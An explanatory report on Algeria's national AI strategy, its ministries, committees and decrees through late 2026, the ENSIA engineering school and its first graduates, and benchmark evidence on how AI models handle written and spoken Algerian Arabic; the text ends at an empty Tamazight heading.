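# Algeria's national AI strategy and Higher National School of AI

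## What is Algeria's AI strategy, and how far has it got?

Algeria's national artificial intelligence strategy is a government plan to train AI specialists, build computing capacity and bring AI into public services and the economy. It grew out of a research strategy that the higher education ministry launched in January 2021. A council of Algerian experts presented a wider version in December 2024, and the ministry has been carrying out parts of it since August 2026. The state also runs an engineering school for AI, the École Nationale Supérieure d'Intelligence Artificielle (ENSIA), which opened at Sidi Abdellah near Algiers in the 2021-22 academic year.

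No full text of the strategy appears to be public. Outsiders know it from speeches, ministry statements and mostly short press reports, which conflict even on whether the government has adopted it.

### Who decides

Algeria's AI strategy needs approval from the Council of Ministers, the cabinet chaired by President Abdelmadjid Tebboune. The government meeting, a separate cabinet session chaired by Prime Minister Sifi Ghrieb, reviews drafts first. The strategy came before a government meeting in May 2026, but it is unclear whether it got any further.

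Much of the work falls to the Ministry of Higher Education and Scientific Research, under Kamel Baddari. It launched the first strategy and chairs the meetings on implementing the current one. The Ministry of Knowledge Economy, Start-ups and Micro-enterprises is responsible for young technology companies. The High Commission for Digitalisation, whose head holds ministerial rank, runs the digital transformation of the whole state. *The Legal Framework regulating the High Commission for Digitization* (Bouaoune, 2025) describes it as the principal authority for Algeria's move to a digital society. The commission has its own strategy. High Commissioner Meriem Benmouloud announced in July 2024 that the digital transformation plan was ready for implementation, according to Ecofin Agency's *Algeria Unveils AI Strategy to Boost Digital Transformation* (2024). Algeria therefore has separate plans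 for digitalisation and AI, which overlap considerably but have different people in charge.

### From a research plan to six pillars

The first version of the strategy, for research and innovation in AI, was mainly about universities. Abdelbaki Benziane, then higher education minister, launched it at a conference on 18 January 2021. Sawahel (2021), in *Strategy for research in artificial intelligence launched*, reported that it aimed to improve AI skills through education, training and research. Mokhtar Sellami, a research official, told Sawahel that the plan would encourage graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to build applications in bioinformatics, and that it was also meant to cover computer vision, autonomous systems and decision support. Sellami also mentioned support for start-ups and two new institutions for data and AI.

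January 2021 is the safer date for the public launch, because Sawahel wrote within weeks of the launch conference and gives its exact day. A later account, Middle East AI News' *AI stakeholders convene to advance Algeria's national strategy*, dates the first launch to 2019 and the plan itself to 2020–2030. Drafting may well have started in 2019.

The strategy widened after the government set up the Scientific Council for AI on 26 June 2023. The two ministries signed a joint decree at a ceremony hosted by ENSIA and the neighbouring national school of mathematics (ENSIA, 2023). The council reports to both the higher education minister and the start-up minister. It advises on creating a suitable environment for AI, designing training programmes and finding international partners for teaching and research, but has no power to spend money or bind a ministry. Professor Mérouane Debbah heads the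 council, which draws on Algerian experts at home and abroad. In the same year, a major revision brought the strategy's number of pillars to six, according to Middle East AI News.

Debbah presented the result on 7 December 2024 at the third African Start-up Conference in Algiers. Ecofin Agency reported this as the launch of the national strategy, which aims to develop AI solutions locally and rely less on imported technology. But the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, in its entry for 8 December 2024, *Scientific Council for AI announced draft National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, records that the council announced the adoption of a draft and lists its status as "under deliberation". An advisory council can approve its own draft without government approval, which probably explains why some accounts say the strategy was adopted in 2024.

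The council also convened officials and experts at the international conference centre in Algiers to discuss carrying out the strategy between 2025 and 2030. The conference probably took place in late 2024, because an undated Middle East AI News article about it describes the council's founding in 2023 as "last year" and counts African investments announced "during 2024". The tracker's entry for 8 December may concern the same conference, but this is a guess.

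Middle East AI News lists the six pillars as research and innovation, skills, infrastructure, the AI "ecosystem", regulation and priority sectors. The list gives only headings, so the details have to come from what officials have said and done since.

The research pillar covers funding AI research and moving it into industry. It includes the AI research centre and national research programme that the ministry took up in 2026. The skills pillar covers degrees, doctorates and shorter training. Algeria started from a fairly large base, with 57,702 computer science students and 74 master's programmes in AI across 52 universities in 2024. The clearest numerical target in the strategy's public record is to train 50,000 AI specialists by 2030, according to Le Courrier d'Algérie's *ENSEIGNEMENT SUPERIEUR : 50 000 spécialistes en IA formés à l’horizon 2030* in September 2026. That is nearly as many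 people as were studying computer science in Algeria in 2024. How hard the target is to meet depends on who counts as a specialist, since a short course involves far less training than an engineering degree.

The infrastructure pillar covers data centres, networks and high-performance computing, which means large clusters of processors, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), on which developers train AI models. The ecosystem pillar concerns companies, and Debbah spoke of helping start-ups provide what businesses need. Middle East AI News counted the national data protection authority, which enforces Law 18-07 of 2018 on personal data, as early progress on regulation. The sixth pillar covers the sectors where AI should come first. The best guide to these sectors is the ministry's plans for doctoral schools, which cover health, energy, water, transport, agriculture and public administration.

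The description had changed again by May 2026, when the prime minister's office spoke of three "structural axes" (data, digital infrastructure and human skills) without explaining how they relate to the six pillars. Because no text has been published, nobody outside government can tell whether the shorter list summarises the same document or the draft changed a good deal in eighteen months.

### Is it adopted?

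On 25 May 2026 Ghrieb chaired a government meeting on the strategy. The statement from the prime minister's office, which Algerian Radio's *Government Meeting* (2026) carries in full, refers to a review of the "draft" strategy. Action plans, with priorities and a set pace, were to follow "its adoption by the Council of Ministers". The Council had therefore not yet adopted the strategy, although some reports date its adoption to that day.

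Published accounts of the Council of Ministers meetings on 7 June, 21 June and 12 July list no item on the AI strategy. For 7 June, allAfrica's *Algérie* (2026), a reprint of that day's communiqué, lists a mining railway, the summer season, the distribution of sheep for Eid and food-testing laboratories. The 21 June communiqué, also in allAfrica's *Algérie* (2026), reports that President Tebboune discussed the new national portal for digital services and told the High Commissioner for Digitalisation to draw up a national social map before the autumn. Neither the agenda nor his instructions on it mention the AI strategy. For 12 July, *النص الكامل لبيان اجتماع مجلس الوزراء* (2026), from the state news agency APS, has an agenda summary that lists the digital portal again, cooperation with Niger and Chad, the start-up ecosystem and the tourist season. An agenda summary is weaker evidence than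 a full communiqué, and the start-up item could have touched on AI, but governments usually put the adoption of a national strategy at the top.

Less than four weeks later, the higher education ministry held its first meeting on implementing the strategy. Either the Council of Ministers approved the text in between, or the ministry went ahead with a draft. Press accounts of the ministry's meetings in August and October give no adoption date or decree number. Until a communiqué or decree confirms its adoption, it is safest to describe the strategy as a draft that the ministry is already carrying out.

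The gap may matter less than it sounds, because adoption would give the plan the president's political backing but would not by itself create an agency or release money. Those steps require decrees and budget decisions, and some of the decrees now exist.

### The 2026 roadmap and its committees

Baddari chaired the first coordination meeting with other ministries and national bodies on 5 August 2026. According to El Khabar's *خطة عمل مشتركة لتجسيد الإستراتيجية الوطنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*, the participants agreed the main lines of a roadmap:

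- sovereign, open-source AI models for government, meaning models that the state develops and runs under its own control
- computing centres where research centres and start-ups can train models inside the country
- intensive training programmes with universities and research institutions
- a research centre and specialised research units to carry academic work into industry
- secure national data centres to process and store administrative and public data

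They also set up a joint committee to track progress against a timetable. L'Expression's *IA : l’Algérie s’ouvre les portes du futur* described it as the move from general directions to action, after years of groundwork that included a white paper from the national AI research network.

A state can build a model that is both "sovereign" and "open-source" by adapting one that anyone may download and running it on its own machines. It could also train one from scratch, which takes far more computing power and data. The roadmap, as El Khabar reported it, does not specify which approach the ministry intends, so it is hard to say how much hardware the plan needs.

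Algeria created five thematic committees in September to implement its AI strategy. *Algeria Creates Five Committees to Implement AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) highlights that one of them is devoted to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. All five reported to Baddari on 20 October, at the fifth meeting of the ministries involved. The table shows their progress as reported in L'Expression's *Enseignement supérieur*, along with the details that the ministry left out.

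| Committee | Progress on 20 October 2026 | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Data and infrastructure | Outline of a plan for governing data and buying infrastructure | Quantities, sites, suppliers |
| Financing | First estimates of the public money for infrastructure; talks with companies about a joint fund | The estimates; who would pay into the fund |
| Large language models | Division of work on a model for Algerian tax law, with the tax directorate taking part; equipment in place | The underlying model; how anyone will test it |
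| Doctoral training | Design of a national doctoral school and of further schools by sector; competition for 102 places "soon" | The date of the competition |
| International cooperation | Continuing coordination with the foreign ministry | Any named partner or agreement |

The tax-law model is the most concrete item because it has a user and a deadline. The ministry promised to deliver it within four months, by around 20 February 2027. The short schedule suggests that the team will adapt an existing model to tax texts. Tax law is a sensible place to begin because the texts are official and the tax directorate can judge the answers. Success there would be little evidence of how well a model handles spoken Algerian Arabic or Tamazight, which is a much harder problem.

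The 102 doctoral places are in a school that pools three national computing schools, in Algiers, Béjaïa and Sidi Bel Abbès. The AI research network also outlined a draft executive decree for a national research programme on AI and planned a call for projects from November. In October, the doctoral competition had not yet taken place and the decree was still a draft.

### Paying for GPUs

The day before the committees reported, Baddari had met company representatives to discuss funding. They agreed that Algeria needed a national programme running to 2030, according to El Khabar's *الجزائر تسطر برنامجا للذكاء الاصطناعي يمتد إلى غاية 2030*. Public and private companies would help pay for GPUs. Further money would go to national-priority research projects and a research centre for AI and data. The ministry also wants a special recruitment scheme, with competitive salaries, to attract top scientists,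 including Algerians working abroad.

The ministry named no sum, no contributing company and no number of GPUs. It left these to a joint group of companies, public bodies and the national committee for implementing the strategy, which is to write a roadmap setting out needs, contributions, a phased timetable and indicators of success. The call for a timetable is a little odd, since the August follow-up committee was already supposed to monitor progress against one. Presumably the August timetable was incomplete, or did not cover the parts that depend on company money.

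It is also unclear whether the research centre exists. The roadmap in August included plans to create one, but in October the ministry spoke of supporting and strengthening it, as though it already existed. Neither account gives an opening date, a budget or a director.

### The November decrees

The firmest legal steps of the year came from elsewhere in the state, in three presidential decrees on bodies under the High Commission for Digitalisation. The decrees appeared in issue 81 of the official gazette, and the commission announced them on 27 November 2026. allAfrica's *Algérie* (2026), a reprint of the APS dispatch on that announcement, describes all three.

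Decree 26-362 creates a national agency to develop data centres. The agency gives the commission technical support and builds, manages, modernises and maintains the data centres that the commission entrusts to it, along with related infrastructure. Its remit expressly includes infrastructure for AI. L'Expression's *Les centres de données et les systèmes d’informations confiés à 2 agences* adds that the agency must keep these facilities available and secure.

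Decree 26-363 creates an agency for information systems and digital solutions. According to allAfrica, the agency is to develop basic software, operating systems and solutions for AI and other new technologies. L'Expression's shorter summary lists "reference solutions" instead of AI, so AI may be one of several items in the agency's mandate.

Decree 26-359, which has less to do with AI, sets out how the national authority for electronic certification works and places it under the commission. The authority regulates, supervises and develops trust services, which include electronic signatures. In its communiqué, the commission listed the authority as one of three new bodies, but a decree on "organisation and functioning" seems more likely to reorganise an existing body.

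The new agencies' responsibilities overlap with the higher education ministry's in at least two areas, computing and software. In computing, Baddari's committee on data and infrastructure is planning purchases and the ministry is asking companies to pay for GPUs, while the data-centre agency now has a legal mandate to build and run AI infrastructure. The agency may have little to do with the GPUs if they go to universities, but if they go into national data centres, researchers will depend on a body that doesn't report to the ministry. In software, the committee on language models and the information-systems agency could both end up building AI tools for government.

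Advisory roles also increasingly overlap. On 21 June the Council of Ministers approved a high council for Algerian scientists abroad, an advisory body under the presidency. The Scientific Council for AI already brings in experts from abroad, and the ministry's recruitment scheme targets the same people. Press accounts of the October meetings describe no role for the Scientific Council in the work, so its current role is unclear.

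If the two sides disagree, the commission appears to have the stronger formal position, because its agencies are based on presidential decrees, while the ministry's committees seem to have come out of its own meetings. But the ministry started about four months earlier and has the researchers and a model under development. In early December 2026, the agencies were barely a week old and were not yet working organisations.

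### Money and the critics

The only sum on record for AI companies is a small investment fund of 1.5 billion dinars, about 11 million US dollars, for start-ups in AI, cybersecurity and robotics. L'Expression reported in August 2026 that the fund had been announced in February 2025. In its passage on the fund, the newspaper does not say who provides the money or name any start-up that received it. The fund is separate from the joint fund that the financing committee was still discussing in October 2026, and nothing suggests that it was meant to buy computing power for researchers. State research projects also took up AI in 2025, including work on detecting diseases of vegetable crops from pictures of leaves and on the early prediction of autism. L'Expression gives no budgets for these projects.

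At the start of the strategy, in 2021, Mahieddine Djoudi, an Algerian computer scientist at the University of Poitiers in France, told Sawahel that the poor quality of the country's computers, the late arrival of digital technology and a total absence of AI culture, especially in universities, would hinder it. Djoudi called for workstations, high-performance computing centres, better networks and cloud computing. Bouraoui Seyfallah, of the Houari Boumediene university of science and technology, focused more on coordination, saying that universities should set short-, medium- and long-term objectives and help to close the gap between AI researchers and industry.

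These comments concern the first strategy, and named Algerian critics of the 2026 programme are hard to find. The complaint about computing still applies, though. Middle East AI News listed computing resources, digitisation and data readiness as significant gaps in 2024, and in 2026 the ministry was looking for companies to help it buy GPUs.

International rankings are a weaker guide. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranked Algeria 118th of 172 countries for government AI readiness in 2020 and 120th of 193 in 2023, with a score of 35.99 out of 100. Middle East AI News read this as little change, but the list had grown, and Algeria went from being ahead of 54 countries to 73. That could reflect slight progress or just the addition of less prepared countries. The index measures how ready a government is to use AI in public services, so it is a poor measure of the quality of a country's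 researchers.

Officials do not seem to have answered the academics directly. The closest they have come is the 2026 programme, which includes most of what Djoudi asked for, and the ministry's remark in October that investing in AI means investing in knowledge and people as well as equipment. On coordination, they have responded by creating more committees. The joint group with the companies now has to say who will pay how much, and by when. The ministry has not announced a date for its roadmap.

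## What does the national AI school teach, and what has it produced?

ENSIA trains engineers in AI and data science over five years. It opened almost two years before the government set up the Scientific Council for AI. Its first 105 engineers graduated in June 2026. The school is small and hard to get into, and there is little evidence yet of where its graduates have gone.

### How the school began

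The Council of Ministers approved ENSIA on 18 April 2021, along with a twin school for mathematics. *President of the Republic chairs the periodic meeting of Council of Ministers* (2021), the communiqué carried by the state broadcaster ENTV, gives each school 1,000 places at Sidi Abdellah and provides for two presidential decrees to create them. President Tebboune wanted more specialised schools "directed towards the economy of tomorrow". He was already concerned about brain drain, and asked for legal mechanisms to fight it and support the schools' graduates.

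A government meeting examined the draft decrees on 15 August. According to the official statement in Echaab (2021), an Arabic-language daily, both schools come under Law 99-05, the 1999 general law on higher education. Tebboune presumably signed the decrees within weeks, since a state television report from before the October opening, reposted as Jazair Hope's *Higher Schools of Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the schools as already created by presidential decree. None of these accounts gives the founding decree's number or date.

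The AI school and the mathematics school were due to start their first classes on 3 October 2021, with 200 places each. About 8,000 people applied to the AI school and 1,000 to the mathematics school, according to the AI news site ActuIA. The minister at the time, Abdelbaki Benziane, planned to have one teacher for every ten students. Ministry officials said a team of experts had written the curriculum with help from Algerians living abroad. They named China, the United Kingdom, Japan, France and the United States as the first partner countries, but it is unclear what came of those partnerships.

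The campus is about 30 kilometres west of central Algiers. L'Expression reported in August 2026 that the state had set aside a large sum in 2023 to build the two schools, but did not give the amount. Teaching had begun in 2021, so the money probably went on permanent buildings. Managers' *Une nouvelle école nationale supérieure de cybersécurité à Alger* (2024) reports that a presidential decree added a cybersecurity school to the site in 2024. Twala's campus report, *Algeria*, lists five schools in all, including one for nanotechnology and one for autonomous systems, and mentions some international students.

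### Getting in and staying in

Applicants to the first intake needed at least 16 out of 20 in the baccalaureate (the secondary school leaving exam) and a minimum mark in mathematics, according to Times Higher Education's undated profile, *National School of Artificial Intelligence (ENSIA)*. The threshold may have changed since.

Under ENSIA's *Student Information Booklet* (2023), students may repeat only one year of the degree, and it cannot be the first. The school may dismiss anyone who fails the first year or fails twice in later years, although some can transfer to a different degree elsewhere.

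ENSIA generally teaches all its courses in English, with lecture notes also in English, according to its own programme overview. ActuIA reported a plan to teach in Arabic, French and English, and Times Higher Education lists English and French, but the school's overview is the better guide to current practice. English suits a field whose research appears mostly in that language, but it also makes it easier for graduates to work abroad.

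### The five-year degree

The degree starts with a preparatory cycle of mathematics and computer science. Students spend a smaller share of their time on both subjects in the first year of the second cycle, then specialise. Algerian engineering schools usually divide their five-year degrees into two preparatory years and three years of engineering.

The course tables in ENSIA's *Engineering Degree* show how theoretical the beginning is. The first semester has 25.5 hours of classes a week for 15 weeks:

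| First-semester course | Hours a week | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational mathematics | 9 | 4 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 6 | 3 |
| Digital systems | 3 | 3 |
| Information technology essentials | 3 | 2 |
| English | 3 | 1 |
| Critical thinking and creativity | 1.5 | 1 |

Mathematics takes more than a third of the hours, and there is no AI course yet. Teaching mathematics first is sensible, since machine learning depends heavily on linear algebra, calculus and probability, though students have to wait for the subject they came to study. In each subject, the final exam counts for 60% of the mark and work during the semester for 40%.

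Times Higher Education lists programming, databases, software engineering, computer security, entrepreneurship and project management among the later subjects. ENSIA's specialisation courses fall into five areas: machine learning, natural language processing, computer vision, data science, and a combined area for cybersecurity and the internet of things (everyday devices connected to a network). Optional courses cover newer fields. In their fourth year, students also work on projects with companies, according to the trade site AlgeriaTech (2026).

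Security has a clear place in the degree, but there is less evidence that ethics and AI safety do. Cybersecurity teaches engineers to protect computers and networks from attackers, while AI safety is about whether a model behaves as its developers intended, which can fail even without an attacker. Neither ethics nor AI safety is one of the five areas, and neither has a course in the first semester, where the closest subject is critical thinking. A later or optional course may well cover them, but the school doesn't advertise one in its overview, which emphasizes entrepreneurship and leadership.

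### Research, equipment and projects

ENSIA has so far done much more teaching than research. Its mission statement includes making up for Algeria's lack of researchers in data science, computer vision, language and speech processing, and related fields, but the school had no doctoral students in its first five years. At the graduation ceremony in June 2026, its director, Abdelmalek Bachir, said a research laboratory would open and the first doctoral students would arrive in the next academic year, according to L'Expression's *L'Algérie a ses ingénieurs en IA*.

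It is unclear whether either has started. The 102 doctoral places that the ministry was preparing in October belong to other schools, so they don't show that ENSIA's own programme is under way.

The school's equipment is also hard to judge. Middle East AI News' *Algerian PM reviews AI strategy status, Dzair portal launch* (2026) lists the inauguration of a data centre at the school among recent developments. The data centre's value for research depends on how many GPUs it has and who may use them. Ordinary servers can host coursework and websites but would be of little use for training large models.

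A national centre for AI and virtual learning opened on the same campus on 10 June 2026, according to AlgeriaTech. Despite the name, its main purpose seems to be remote and hybrid teaching, with shared equipment for educators, researchers and students across the country. This suggests that it is different from the national AI research centre in the ministry's roadmap. AlgeriaTech is not a very careful source, however. The same article dates the presentation of the national strategy to September 2024 instead of December.

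On the available evidence, the school's main product is the engineers it trains. Its student projects are known mostly by their aims. Twala's introduction to them mentions reducing medical errors, supporting education and developing sustainable transport, but gives no results showing whether the projects work. A tool to reduce medical errors, for example, would have to be tried on real cases and compared with what doctors do without it. Winners of international science competitions and some start-ups received awards at the graduation ceremony, but L'Expression does not name them or describe what they built.

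### The first 105 engineers

Higher education minister Kamel Baddari presided over the ceremony on 29 June 2026. ENSIA had 105 graduates and the mathematics school 50. Each school had planned 200 places for its first year. If ENSIA filled all its places in 2021, only about half of that intake graduated on time. The strict rules on failure could explain much of the gap, and students who repeated a year should graduate in 2027. Or the school may have admitted fewer than 200 students. Reports of the ceremony don't give the actual 2021 enrolment.

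On graduation day, Baddari promised that the graduates would have immediate work contracts through direct recruitment, and El Khabar's headline called their jobs guaranteed. The article names no employers and gives no number of contracts, so it doesn't show where the 105 graduates went. Baddari also took the presence of national companies at the ceremony as a sign of growing demand for graduates. Demand may be strong, but attendance is weak evidence of it because sending a representative takes little effort.

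The useful figures would be how many graduates had a job in AI after six months, how many were studying for a doctorate, and how many of each group were still in Algeria. These figures are missing, which is just about excusable this early but won't be by the summer of 2027.

### Will they stay?

The main reason to expect many graduates to leave Algeria is pay. AlgeriaTech puts starting salaries for software developers in Algeria at 60,000 to 120,000 dinars a month, or roughly 5,300 to 10,600 US dollars a year. It estimates that ENSIA graduates could earn 60,000 to 80,000 euros a year in Germany and 45,000 to 65,000 in France, where even the lowest figure is more than four times the highest Algerian one.

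These numbers deserve caution because AlgeriaTech gives no source for them next to the claim, and living costs in Algeria are much lower. The site also calls pay the largest driver of emigration among ENSIA graduates, although the school had no graduates before the end of June 2026. Pay is a plausible reason to leave, but there is no count yet of people who have left. Visas, family and the quality of the work on offer will also matter. AlgeriaTech warns that engineers stuck with routine data cleaning tend to leave within a year or so, a problem employers could fix without matching German salaries.

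In 2021 Tebboune asked for legal mechanisms to support graduates, but it is unclear whether any law or decree followed. In 2026 Baddari offered graduates direct recruitment and the prospect of doctoral study from September, and urged them to remain loyal to their schools. The guest of honour at the event was Elias Zerhouni, who coordinated the founding meeting of the new high council for Algerian scientists abroad.

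Of these, the doctoral places are probably the most useful, at least for graduates who want a research career. Many talented students go abroad for a doctorate and stay there, so a funded place at home with decent computing gives them one less reason to leave. Delays weaken this benefit, because a graduate who expected to start in September and is still waiting in December has good reason to apply abroad.

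Emigration has also brought Algeria some benefits. Algerians abroad helped write ENSIA's curriculum, and the Scientific Council relies on them too. The state seems to have accepted this, since it is trying to keep new graduates while building ties with those who left long ago. But occasional advice from experts abroad does not replace the daily work of engineers in Algeria.

### AI teaching in the rest of the country

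Even if every graduate stayed in Algeria and each class from 2027 onwards reached 200, ENSIA would supply about 900 engineers by 2030, less than 2% of the 50,000 specialists Algeria wants by then. The school's full capacity is 1,000 students, while about 58,000 people were studying computer science in Algeria in 2024.

Most AI teaching therefore happens in ordinary universities. Middle East AI News and AlgeriaTech both repeat the national totals for AI master's programmes and computer science students, but neither cites a published ministry table. The student total covers all of computer science, so the number studying AI must be much lower.

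University of Khenchela's *Identity record training* (2025) describes an academic master's in AI in eastern Algeria, open to people who already have a bachelor's degree in computing. Students are taught and write their academic work in French. They specialise in AI after a general computing degree, whereas ENSIA's students enter a school devoted to AI straight after secondary school.

Sidi Abdellah, where ENSIA is based, is also no longer the only place to study for an engineering degree in AI. The University of Setif's *State Engineer in Artificial Intelligence* describes an engineering programme with courses in databases, compilers, numerical analysis and software engineering, and a 42-hour introduction to the foundations of AI. Sidi Abdellah may still be unique in its entry marks and its concentration of specialised schools.

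The higher education ministry is trying to spread AI beyond computer science departments through "AI houses", which are centres inside universities. Its *Programme national pour le développement et l'accompagnement des maisons de l'IA* (2025) offers them support for training and for research on state priorities such as health and energy security. It assesses the houses on four indicators: whether a university has created one, who its members are, what equipment it has and how suitable its planned activities are. None of these measures how many people learned something or what they did with it afterwards.

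Courses outside the universities are much shorter. In April 2026 Algeria launched a national AI training programme at a vocational institute in El Rahmania, as part of a drive to train up to 500,000 information technology specialists and reduce the loss of skilled workers. AlgeriaTech describes eight weeks of intensive teaching followed by four weeks of project work on real business cases. Courses like this could help Algeria nominally meet its 2030 target, but they would do much less to supply the researchers and model builders that the ministry's plans require. Algeria still depends on ENSIA and the stronger university programmes to train those people.

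## How well can AI handle the languages Algerians speak?

AI models read written Algerian Arabic fairly well, and automatic tests suggest that the best commercial ones can write it too. Small open models, which a national project might build on, are much worse at writing it than at reading it. Speech recognition is still poor. AI's ability in Tamazight is harder to judge because the main recent tests cover only Arabic.

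### Standard Arabic, Darja and Tamazight

Algerians learn standard Arabic at school and use it in official texts, books and newspapers, but most speak Darja in daily life. *DziriBERT* (Abdaoui et al., 2021) describes Darja as based mainly on standard Arabic, with influences from Tamazight, French, Turkish, Spanish, Italian and English, and some vocabulary of its own. Tamazight is a separate language. Its varieties in Algeria include Kabyle east of Algiers, Chaoui in the Aurès mountains and Tuareg speech in the Sahara.

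The constitution makes Arabic the national and official language. It has recognised Tamazight as a national language since 2002 and as an official one since 2016, in all the varieties used in the country. Darja has no official status.

Online, though, Darja dominates. Abdaoui and colleagues cite a survey in which 74.6% of Algerian web content, mostly from Facebook, was in dialect, and 62% of that was in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. Arabizi writers use digits for sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks, as in *mli7* ("good"), an example from *SentiALG* (2018). They also often switch into French. French words make up 36% of the NArabizi treebank, a collection of Algerian sentences in Latin letters with hand-marked grammar, according to *Enriching the NArabizi Treebank* (Riabi, Mahamdi and Seddah, 2023).

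### How a short sentence goes wrong

*The interplay between language similarity and script* (Touileb and Barnes, 2021) lists mistakes in the first version of this treebank. For example, the annotation translated *mabka* as "not cry" in the sentence *mabka fiha ghure sehab elderaham*, which means "the only ones remaining are those with money".

The mistake is easy to make because *ma* can mean "not" and *bka* can mean "cried". Here *bka* means "remained", a different verb that people spell in Arabic script with the letter for *q* instead of *k*. Typing *mabqa* or *mab9a* would have avoided the confusion, but a model would have more spellings to learn. *Ghure* is also a variant spelling of a word that people often write *ghir*. Together with *ma* it means "only", so a reader who misses it is likely to misread the whole sentence.

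Language models process text as short pieces, usually common words or parts of words. A word with five spellings becomes five different sequences of pieces, and each appears less often in training. The mention of money should make "remaining" more likely than "crying", but only if the model recognises *elderaham* ("the money"), which joins the article and the noun.

Switching between languages adds another problem. *Vive toi mbolhi* ("long live you, Mbolhi") combines two French words with the name of an Algerian footballer. The name was annotated as an adjective meaning "crazy", probably because it resembles the Darja word *mahboul*. In each case, the mistake was in the annotation that models learn from. Riabi and colleagues explain that the translators were not always Algerian and often misread local expressions.

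### The first datasets and models

The Parallel Arabic Dialect Corpus (PADIC), from 2015, was an early attempt to supply Algerian data for translation. Its makers used everyday conversations, films and television programmes in the dialects of Algiers and Annaba, according to *Automatic Arabic Dialect Identification Systems for Written Texts* (2020). *TURJUMAN* (2022) describes the corpus's 6,400 sentences as aligned with standard Arabic and the Tunisian, Palestinian and Syrian dialects.

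Researchers usually score translation with BLEU, which measures how much a machine translation's wording overlaps with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. *Arabic natural language processing* (2019) reports scores of up to 67.31 on PADIC for translation between the dialects of Algiers and Annaba, which is high, but the two dialects are very close. Translating into standard Arabic is harder from the Algiers dialect than from the Annaba dialect, which *ASDA* (2017) attributes to the Annaba dialect being closer to standard Arabic.

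DziriBERT, released in 2021, was the first language model trained specifically on Algerian dialect. Abdaoui and colleagues collected 1.2 million tweets from large Algerian cities and kept 1.1 million, about 150 megabytes of text. They hid a quarter of the word pieces and trained the model to fill them in. Training took about ten days on one GPU. The model can classify text by topic or sentiment but cannot hold a conversation.

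DziriBERT did best on Arabizi. On sentences from the NArabizi treebank, it identified the topic correctly 62.8% of the time, against 49.3% for the next best model, and the sentiment 63.5% of the time, against 58.0%. On tweets mostly in Arabic script, it roughly tied with MARBERT, an Arabic model trained on almost a thousand times as much text. A small amount of the right data helped a lot, although 63.5% is still not very good for a choice among four kinds of sentiment.

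Riabi and colleagues' version of the treebank has only 1,287 sentences, taken from an older collection of Algerian web text and from popular songs. They corrected the word divisions, grammar and translations, and added labels for names and offensive language. The treebank is probably most useful now for testing how well AI handles Arabizi, since it is far too small to train a modern chatbot.

### How current models do on written Darja

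Until recently, it was difficult to get a chatbot to answer in dialect. In *AL-QASIDA*, Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on eight dialects, including Algerian. The models understood dialect better than they produced it, and mostly answered in standard Arabic. One of the researchers needed 14 turns of conversation to get ChatGPT to use Egyptian Arabic. The team argued that the final stages of training, which rely heavily on formal text, can make models less likely to use dialect. Putting a few examples in the prompt helped.

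*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful recent results. GPT-4o drafted short conversations in standard Arabic. Two native speakers from each of 13 countries, including Algeria, then corrected them and translated them into their own dialect. The table shows the results for translation from standard Arabic into Algerian, scored out of 5 by GPT-5.

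| Model | BLEU (0–100) | Meaning kept (1–5) | Correct dialect (1–5) | Overall (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.9 | 4.86 | 4.72 | 4.44 |
| ALLaM-7B, a small Arabic model | 9.7 | 4.39 | 2.10 | 3.03 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small multilingual model | 6.4 | 3.35 | 1.40 | 2.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B after extra training on dialect | 8.8 | 2.06 | 1.97 | 2.09 |

When ALLaM translates standard Arabic into Darja (Algerian Arabic), it keeps most of the meaning but doesn't sound Algerian. It translates Darja into standard Arabic almost as well as GPT-5, with a BLEU score of 34.3 against 36.0. So a small open model could already help an office read messages in Darja, but replying in Darja is much harder for it.

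GPT-5's high marks call for some caution because it was grading itself. Across all 13 countries, it gave its own translations into dialect an average of 4.53 and the human translations 3.86. Al Kautsar and colleagues compared the marks it gave with human marks for Moroccan, Egyptian, Lebanese and Emirati Arabic and found reasonable agreement for the better models, but they did not check Algerian.

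When asked to continue a conversation in Algerian, GPT-5 scored 0.963 out of 1 for quality, but a language detector labelled only 4.5% of its replies as Algerian. The same detector recognised 98.8% of its Moroccan replies and 89.3% of its Tunisian ones. GPT-5 may be writing a general North African Arabic that leans towards Moroccan or Tunisian, or the detector may be bad at recognising Algerian. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier research in which 66% of a dialect detector's apparent errors were not errors, because many sentences are valid in several countries. Algerian readers could settle the question fairly quickly by checking the replies.

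The same dataset has a cultural test in which a model picks the most fitting of three replies, so guessing would score about 33%. On customs specific to Algeria, the Arabic model Hala-9B got 71.6% right when the conversation was in standard Arabic and 60.5% when it was in Darja. Gemma-2-9B's score fell from 65.4% to 50.6%. GPT-5 scored about 95% in dialect across all countries in the dataset. Models released since these tests probably score higher.

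None of this evidence covers Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. The closest recent evidence is from Tunisia. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?* (2025) includes text in Latin letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest in translation into English, with 0.45 out of 1 on METEOR, which gives some credit for synonyms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.37. Algerian Arabizi uses a lot of French, which could make it easier or harder for these models.

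### Speech

Many Algerians would find it easier to talk to a public service than to type to it, but speech recognition is not yet accurate enough in Algerian Arabic. *Arab Voices* (Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 systems by word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds per 100 spoken. The lowest error rate on Algerian Arabic was 78.01, against 10.19 on standard Arabic.

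These were systems that anyone can download, so commercial services may do better. The evidence is also thin. Of the 31 speech datasets that Sullivan and colleagues compiled, only Casablanca contains Algerian dialect, taken from YouTube. Another dataset from Algeria has about two hours of speech, but in standard Arabic.

More training on dialect helps. *Casablanca* (2024) describes extra training of Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, on recordings from several dialects. The word error rate on Algerian fell to 60.33%, about 14 points lower than the previous best, a version of Whisper adapted to Moroccan. Only 27% of characters were wrong, so many of the wrong words must have been nearly right. Some were probably just different spellings, since Darja has no official one. The true performance is therefore better than the word error rate suggests, but still far from what a telephone service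 would need.

### Tamazight

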